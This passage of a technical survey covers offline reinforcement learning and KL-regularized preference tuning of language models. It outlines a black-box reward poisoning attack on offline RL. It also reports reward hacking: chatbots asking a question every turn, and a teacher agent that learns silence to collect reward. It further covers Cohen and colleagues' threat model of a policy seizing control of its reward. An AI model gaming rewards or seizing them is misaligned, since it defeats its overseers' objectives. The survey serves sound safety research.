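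One possible reason is that the theorem assumes the algorithm can detect where the data ends, but a neural network gives smooth estimates, so a state just inside a hazard looks much like one just outside. Another is that the log is finite. If an action causes a disaster one time in 1,000, a log with 100 records of that action has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and the action looks safe. Filtering makes this worse because it deletes the bad outcomes of a risky action and keeps the good ones, which can make the action look as safe as the others.

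Filtering also needs a label for every unsafe event, so the safety information comes from the choice of data instead of the reward. This can still help, because doctors may find it easier to say which cases went wrong than to put a number on every outcome. If a log stops just before a harm because someone intervened, a pessimistic agent can also learn from it to avoid the steps that led up to that point.

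### Broader data

Hopper's medium-replay log is more varied than its medium log. With true rewards, ATAC scored 84.8 on the medium log and 101.5 on the medium-replay log. With negated rewards, it scored 91.5 and 48.1, respectively. The more varied log contains better behavior to learn from, but it also gives the robot more ways to stay upright while making little progress, so which behavior it learns depends on the rewards.

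The worked log shows the same tradeoff. With the true rewards, the lower-confidence-bound rule with a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ picks A, which is worth 0.500. It also picks A if all the rewards are zero, because A has the most records. It still picks A if the logged rewards are negated, since the lower bounds are then −0.605 for A, −0.954 for B and −1.657 for C. On the log of 100,000 decisions with accurate averages, the rule picks B, worth 0.60, with the true rewards. With negated rewards it picks C, worth only 0.10, because C has 2,000 records and its penalty is too small to offset its false value of −0.10.

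Li and colleagues conclude that a large, varied dataset can be a disadvantage without good rewards. This goes against the usual advice to collect data that is as exploratory as possible.

### When the data resist correction

An online agent with a wrong reward can search the whole environment for ways to collect it. A pessimistic offline agent can only choose among behaviors that the log supports, which limits the damage from a badly specified objective but also limits the effect of a well-specified one. For example, negating Hopper's reward is, read literally, an instruction to stop moving forward. The robot trained with the negated reward on the medium log still hopped forward at 91.5% of the expert level, so changing the reward would have had almost no effect even if the owner had wanted it to stop.

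Li and colleagues warn that data can also be biased against what the user wants, so that even the right reward would not produce the right behavior. Suppose a hospital's records stop when a patient goes home healthy, and the learning algorithm treats the missing days as unknown rather than as a success. Pessimism then favors keeping patients in the hospital, where the records continue. A reward for recovery would help only if it exceeded the penalty for leaving the data. They raise the same concern about racial and gender biases in past decisions, which relabeling the rewards may not remove.

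### Deliberately poisoned rewards

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes a more careful attack than negating every reward. The attacker does not know which algorithm the victim will use, and can change each reward, and the rewards in total, only by a limited amount. It finds good and bad policies that the log covers, then changes the rewards so that the bad ones look good and the good ones look bad.

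The attack's guarantee assumes that the victim's algorithm finds a policy within $\delta$ of the best one the log supports, as measured by the rewards it sees. The attack is then guaranteed to push the victim's true return below a level $V$ if, under those rewards, some supported policy with true return below $V$ scores more than $\delta$ higher than every supported policy with true return above $V$. The attacker therefore needs the log to support a bad policy. If every supported policy is good, no choice of rewards can do much harm, which is the same effect that Li and colleagues call positive bias.

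Ordinary logs contain bad policies. On D4RL, the attack worked in most cases against CQL, TD3+BC and IQL, and it was much more efficient than flipping the signs of randomly chosen rewards, which had been the usual test of robustness. Good scores with negated or random rewards are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would withstand carefully chosen false rewards. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on logged human preferences instead of numerical rewards.

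### What benchmark scores measure

If an algorithm scores 94.0 on a log with all the rewards set to zero, a score of 84.8 with true rewards says little about how well it learns from rewards. Li and colleagues suggest running every algorithm on wrong rewards as well, and estimating a log's bias as

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are true returns after training on each wrong reward. If $J^*$ is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for the medium Hopper log and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah log. The second log is therefore a much better test of learning from rewards.

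Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had independently noticed the problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* while looking for datasets for testing learned rewards. They mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. On the medium HalfCheetah log, its return was 4,096 with true rewards and 3,984 with every reward set to the average. In a medium-sized maze, the same change cut its score from 134.6 to 30.5, because that log consists of trips between random places and only the reward identifies the right destination.

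With constant rewards, this algorithm reduces to ordinary behavior cloning. The HalfCheetah result therefore means that true rewards added little to imitation, whereas ATAC's Hopper results were far better than imitation and need the other explanation. Shin and colleagues also showed how strongly rewards can affect behavior when the data are broad. In an open maze, an agent learned to circle counterclockwise using rewards learned from one person's comparisons of short clips, although no trajectory in the data made a full circle.

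Researchers who study learned rewards have since adopted the test. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains on the same three wrong rewards and classifies a dataset as unsuitable if training on them produces high scores. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports IQL's scores with zero rewards and with true rewards for every task, which shows how much room there is for a learned reward to improve the score.

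*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers logs in which people can label only some of the rewards. Its bound on the learned policy's loss has two parts. The first depends on the data and can't be reduced by labeling, while the second depends on uncertainty about the rewards. To shrink the second part, people should label the states that the best policy would visit. That policy isn't known in advance, so the method picks states to label where its reward model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable.

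## Anchoring language models to a reference policy

People who train language models rarely have a true reward, so they compute a substitute from users' reactions or learn one from people's comparisons. The substitute is reliable only for text similar to what those people saw. Many developers therefore use BRAC's remedy, penalizing the model for moving away from a trusted reference model.

### Dialogue models trained on logged conversations

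*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) used a KL penalty to train chatbots from a fixed log. The log had 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies, collected on a website that ran more than 40 dialogue models. The state was the conversation so far, and the action was the next word, from a vocabulary of 20,000.

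The researchers computed the rewards afterwards from the text. A reply earned more if the user responded with positive sentiment, typed more words, kept talking or laughed (they counted occurrences of "ha"). It also earned more for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking a question. The policy $\pi$ maximized

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \frac{r_t}{c}+\log p(a_t|s_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big],$$

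where $p$ is a pretrained dialogue model and $c=2$. Apart from discounting, this is BRAC's value penalty with KL divergence, but $p$ is not a clone of the policy behind the log. The log was small compared with the text used for pretraining, so the researchers expected the pretrained model to be a better guide to realistic language than a clone.

They put the trained chatbots back on the website, where 90 paid workers gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales. The total adds up quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy:

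| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, sampling words from the pretrained model | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning without a penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Q-learning with the KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| The same, with a smooth maximum in the backup | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |

The difference between the methods with and without the penalty was statistically significant. Without the penalty, Q-learning collected reward easily by asking a question every turn and using all 30 permitted words, often in sentences that made no sense. With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

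The penalty prevented this damage. The trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but they did not get higher quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues blame the rewards, which captured only part of what makes a good conversation.

### Preference tuning as an offline problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces hand-written rewards with a learned one. It starts from a reference model $\beta$, usually one that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. The reference model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model $\hat r$, usually assuming that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

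$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they train a policy to maximize $\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an offline problem with a single decision, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. During training, the policy can generate any number of new answers, but only the reward model scores them. An unusual answer with a mistakenly high score is like action D in the worked log, and no person sees it in time to correct the score. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers would help, as new data does in online learning, but it is expensive.

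Too much training on such a reward leads to over-optimization, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that end up writing nonsense. The KL term keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model was trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it also keeps the policy where its language is known to be reasonable, which matters because the reward may not measure that. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the best KL-penalized policy as the reference model updated on evidence supplied by the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites recent work that drops the KL penalty to let models explore more and to save memory.

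Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Under the best KL-penalized policy, the reward of an answer equals $\alpha\log(\pi/\beta)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when a person compares two answers, so DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. It maximizes the sum over the log of

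$$\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_+|x)}{\beta(a_+|x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_-|x)}{\beta(a_-|x)}\Big),$$

where $a_+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $a_-$ is the rejected one.

### How much room each distance leaves for a rare event

Suppose the reference policy produces some kind of harmful answer with probability $q = 10^{-6}$. How probable can that kind of answer become under a new policy that stays within a fixed distance of the reference?

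The cheapest way to raise the probability from $q$ to $p$ is to multiply the probabilities of all the harmful answers by $p/q$ and those of all the others by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The two divergences are then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Setting the KL divergence to 1 and solving numerically gives $p=0.095$. Setting chi-squared to 1 gives $p=q+\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, or about 0.001. If no answer's probability may rise more than tenfold, $p$ is at most $10q$.

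| Limit | Harm is one in a million under the reference | Harm is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Chi-squared of 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Probability ratio of 10 | 0.001% | 0.000000001% |

KL is permissive because the ratio $p/q$ appears only inside a logarithm. If the harm becomes a million times rarer under the reference, the probability of harm that the KL budget allows falls by only about half.

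These three budgets are not equivalent. A ratio of 10 would let a policy always give an answer that the reference gives 10% of the time. Allowing the same change takes a KL of 2.3 or a chi-squared of 9. With the budgets raised to those levels, a one-in-a-million harm could reach 20% under KL, 0.3% under chi-squared and 0.001% under the ratio. The order stays the same, but the sizes of the gaps depend on how one matches the budgets.

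### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues argue that chi-squared is the right distance because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ on the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi|\hat r-r|=\mathbb E_\beta\Big[\frac{\pi}{\beta}\,|\hat r-r|\Big]\le\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)}.$$

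With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a chi-squared divergence of 3, for example, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most 0.1. A bound on KL does not give a comparable guarantee. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on a kind of answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million, and right about everything else, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A policy within a KL of 1 can give such answers 9.5% of the time, which makes its average error 0.095.

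Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log(\pi/\beta)$ with

$$\phi\Big(\frac\pi\beta\Big)=\frac\pi\beta+\log\frac\pi\beta$$

and clips the difference between the two answers' terms to a fixed range. This amounts to penalizing KL plus half of chi-squared. The KL part remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and the formula linking rewards to probabilities then breaks down. The chi-squared part stops probabilities from growing exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With the mixed penalty, the limit is on the order of $1+1/\alpha=11$.

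The paper shows the effect in a small example with a log of 1,000 comparisons. The reference model gives answer 0 half the time, answers 1 and 2 one time in 2,000 each, and answer 3 otherwise. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The learner knows all this except which of answers 1 and 2 has reward 1. In about 14% of such logs, neither answer appears and the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, then with $\alpha=0.05$ the KL policy gives answer 2 about 96% of the time and earns 0.022, while the policy with the mixed penalty gives answer 0 about 99% of the time and earns 0.497. A stronger KL penalty helps, but even the best choice, near $\alpha=0.145$, earns only 0.470.

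Like the theorems for pessimistic methods, the main theorem needs only single-policy coverage. With high probability, and with $\alpha$ chosen to suit a comparison policy $\pi^*$, the learned policy's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most about

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\beta).$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $V_{\max}$ bounds the rewards that the candidate policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of those policies, and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. $C$ is 1 for the reference model, so with enough data $\chi$PO should not do much worse than the model it started from. DPO has no such guarantee unless the log covers every candidate policy.

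The theorem also suggests making $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the penalty weakens as data accumulate. But the best $\alpha$ depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. $\alpha$ can be set without them, but the bound then has $C$ in place of $\sqrt C$.

The other conditions are strict. The candidate policies must include the best one under the mixed penalty, and people's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ comes from that model, and with $R_{\max}=5$ it multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 485 million. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with single-policy coverage alone if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$.

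They tested $\chi$PO on a summarization task, using Pythia-1b, a small language model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. These are the percentages of comparisons won, averaged over three training runs:

| $\alpha$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
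| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, one pass with $\alpha=0.05$, the difference between $\chi$PO and DPO is within the margin of error. $\chi$PO does much less harm than DPO when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long. Part of this advantage arises because the same $\alpha$ is a stronger penalty in $\chi$PO, which stayed closer to the reference model even when measured by KL. The table has only two values of $\alpha$, so it does not show whether a larger one would have protected DPO equally well. Later papers have reused the mixed penalty. One of them, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), uses it in learning from numerical ratings as well as comparisons.

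Chi-squared still measures distance from behavior, not lack of evidence, so it has the same weakness on the worked log as CQL's penalty.

### When a KL penalty is enough

Theorists have since found conditions under which KL regularization alone works well. Their findings can be consistent with those of Huang and colleagues, who measure success by plain reward, because most of the later results are for the penalized score, $\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$.

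*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner can apply the KL formula directly to its estimated rewards, without pessimism, and approach the best penalized score at a rate of $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the formula can raise an answer's probability to at most $e^{1/\alpha}$ times its probability under the reference model, so the reference model's answers cover every policy the formula can produce to some degree.

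However, the bound on the loss includes the factor $e^{1/\alpha}$, which is only 2.7 at $\alpha=1$ but about 22,000 at $\alpha=0.1$. The KL penalty alone is therefore enough when it is strong compared with the range of rewards, but the theory supports adding pessimism when it is weak.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out what pessimism achieves for a single decision. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward before applying the KL formula. With $S$ prompts, $A$ answers and a coverage coefficient $C$, its loss in penalized score is at most about

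$$\frac{SAC}{\alpha n}\ \text{ if }\ \alpha\ge\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

No algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors. If $SAC$ is 100 and the log has a million records, the bound is 0.01 for $\alpha$ below 0.01, then starts to fall, reaching about 0.001 at $\alpha=0.1$.

The combination also helps in the worked log. With $\alpha=0.2$, subtracting $1/\sqrt n$ from each estimate before computing the KL policy cuts that policy's use of C from 16% to 1% and raises its true value from 0.449 to 0.500, which matches the old policy's value.

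Long tasks make the exponential factor worse. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, the bound for KL regularization alone grows exponentially with both $1/\alpha$ and the number of steps, and adding pessimism removes this growth. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that a pessimistic method learns at nearly the best possible rate from a fixed design when $\alpha$ is at least 1.4 times the number of steps, but leaves open whether pessimism is necessary with such a strong penalty. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a penalty of that strength lets the best policy roughly double an action's probability at most, which limits both the harm from errors and how much the policy can improve.

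Two papers extend the case for using KL regularization alone, without pessimism, to games. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains the $1/n$ rate in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games can describe preference tuning when preferences are circular, with each player trying to write answers that people prefer to the other's. This result does not contradict the impossibility proof for circular preferences, because it concerns the solution to the game with the KL penalty, while the proof concerns the game without it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) covers games in which the players' interests only partly conflict.

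### When the anchor is only an imitation

In practice, the reference model is trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates.

Let $\beta$ now be the trusted policy and $\hat\beta$ its imitator. Imitation learning keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\hat\beta)$ small, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\beta)$ small, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ can still be infinite. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some action that the imitator takes 1% of the time. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\hat\beta)$ is only 0.01, and a policy $\pi$ identical to the imitator incurs no penalty, even though $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ is infinite because $\pi$ sometimes takes that action.

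This happens even with a sensible clone. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) builds its clone by adding one to every count, and proves that the divergence from expert to clone shrinks as data accumulate. On the worked log, that clone would give D a probability of 1/104, or about 1%. With a similar clone, BRAC's KL penalty let the policy take D about 21% of the time.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event, such as the first message dated 2030, and then predicts whatever behavior earns the most reward. If the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its initial weight is about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's. The logged data cannot change that ratio, because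 both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far.

When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to that behavior adds at most $\Delta$ bits to a policy's total KL divergence from the imitator, however long the behavior continues. If $\Delta$ were 30, this would be 20.8 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per action over a million actions. The extra program can be short if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

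The conclusion is worrying only if earning nearly the maximum reward is bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume. It could be bad if the surest way to earn that much reward were to seize control of the reward.

Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Mixtral was also the anchor, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

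With a budget of 20, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so more empty replies used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, the agent partly succeeded in doing the same. In longer conversations, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than the trained agent's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

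If a policy always follows a behavior and its KL divergence from the anchor is at most 10, the anchor must give that behavior a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the Mixtral anchor makes this behavior more likely than it is in real conversations. They did not measure how often it occurs in real data.

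### Possible replies

One objection is that real language models are not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues agree, and say that Mixtral and their training process were both too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a simple behavior can incur only a small penalty under a learned reference policy even if people rarely show it. It did not test what happens after an unprecedented event. The teacher's silence also depended on an easily corrected flaw, the score of 0.5 for an empty reply, though correcting it would not remove flaws that nobody has noticed.

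Another reply is to make the imitator better. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the divergence in the other direction, from clone to expert, for the clone that adds one to every count. With $N$ records of a state and $A$ actions, part of the bound is

$$\frac{A}{N+A}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\text{expert}).$$

This shrinks as records of the state accumulate, but a new state has none, so the clone is uniform there. The bound is also infinite if the expert never takes some action, the case that matters most for safety. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that for any imitator and any number of demonstrations, there are inputs and demonstrators for which the expected divergence from imitator to demonstrator is infinite.

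Even a small KL divergence from the imitator to the people it imitates would not guarantee that a policy close to the imitator is also close to those people. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million and people give it $10^{-300}$. The divergence from imitator to people is only 0.0007. A policy within a KL of 1 of the imitator could still take the action 9.5% of the time, and its divergence from the people would then be about 65.

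A limit on probability ratios would work better here, because ratios multiply. If the policy never exceeds 10 times the imitator's probability, and the imitator never exceeds twice that of the people it imitates, the policy never exceeds 20 times the people's probability. The limit has to apply to whole conversations, because a ratio of 1.05 on each of 256 tokens multiplies to about 270,000. The limit also cannot correct a bad anchor. If the imitator gives a harmful action a 1% probability in an unfamiliar situation, a limit of 10 allows the policy to give it 10%.

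Cohen and colleagues propose changing the anchor instead. Their imitator keeps every plausible hypothesis about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability, which is zero when the hypotheses agree. If one hypothesis gives "proceed" and "stop" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator proceeds with probability 0.2, stops with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.7.

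If the true policy is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. The ratio $\pi/\hat\beta$ is then at least as large as $\pi/\beta$ for every action, so a policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the trusted policy. The imitator gives zero probability to any action that people would never take. The idea resembles the lower confidence bounds of pessimistic methods, but it applies the caution to the trusted policy's action probabilities rather than to the reward.

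The theory also implies that requests for help eventually become rare, since the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite number. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator or a faithful approximation for a language model. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns would be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.
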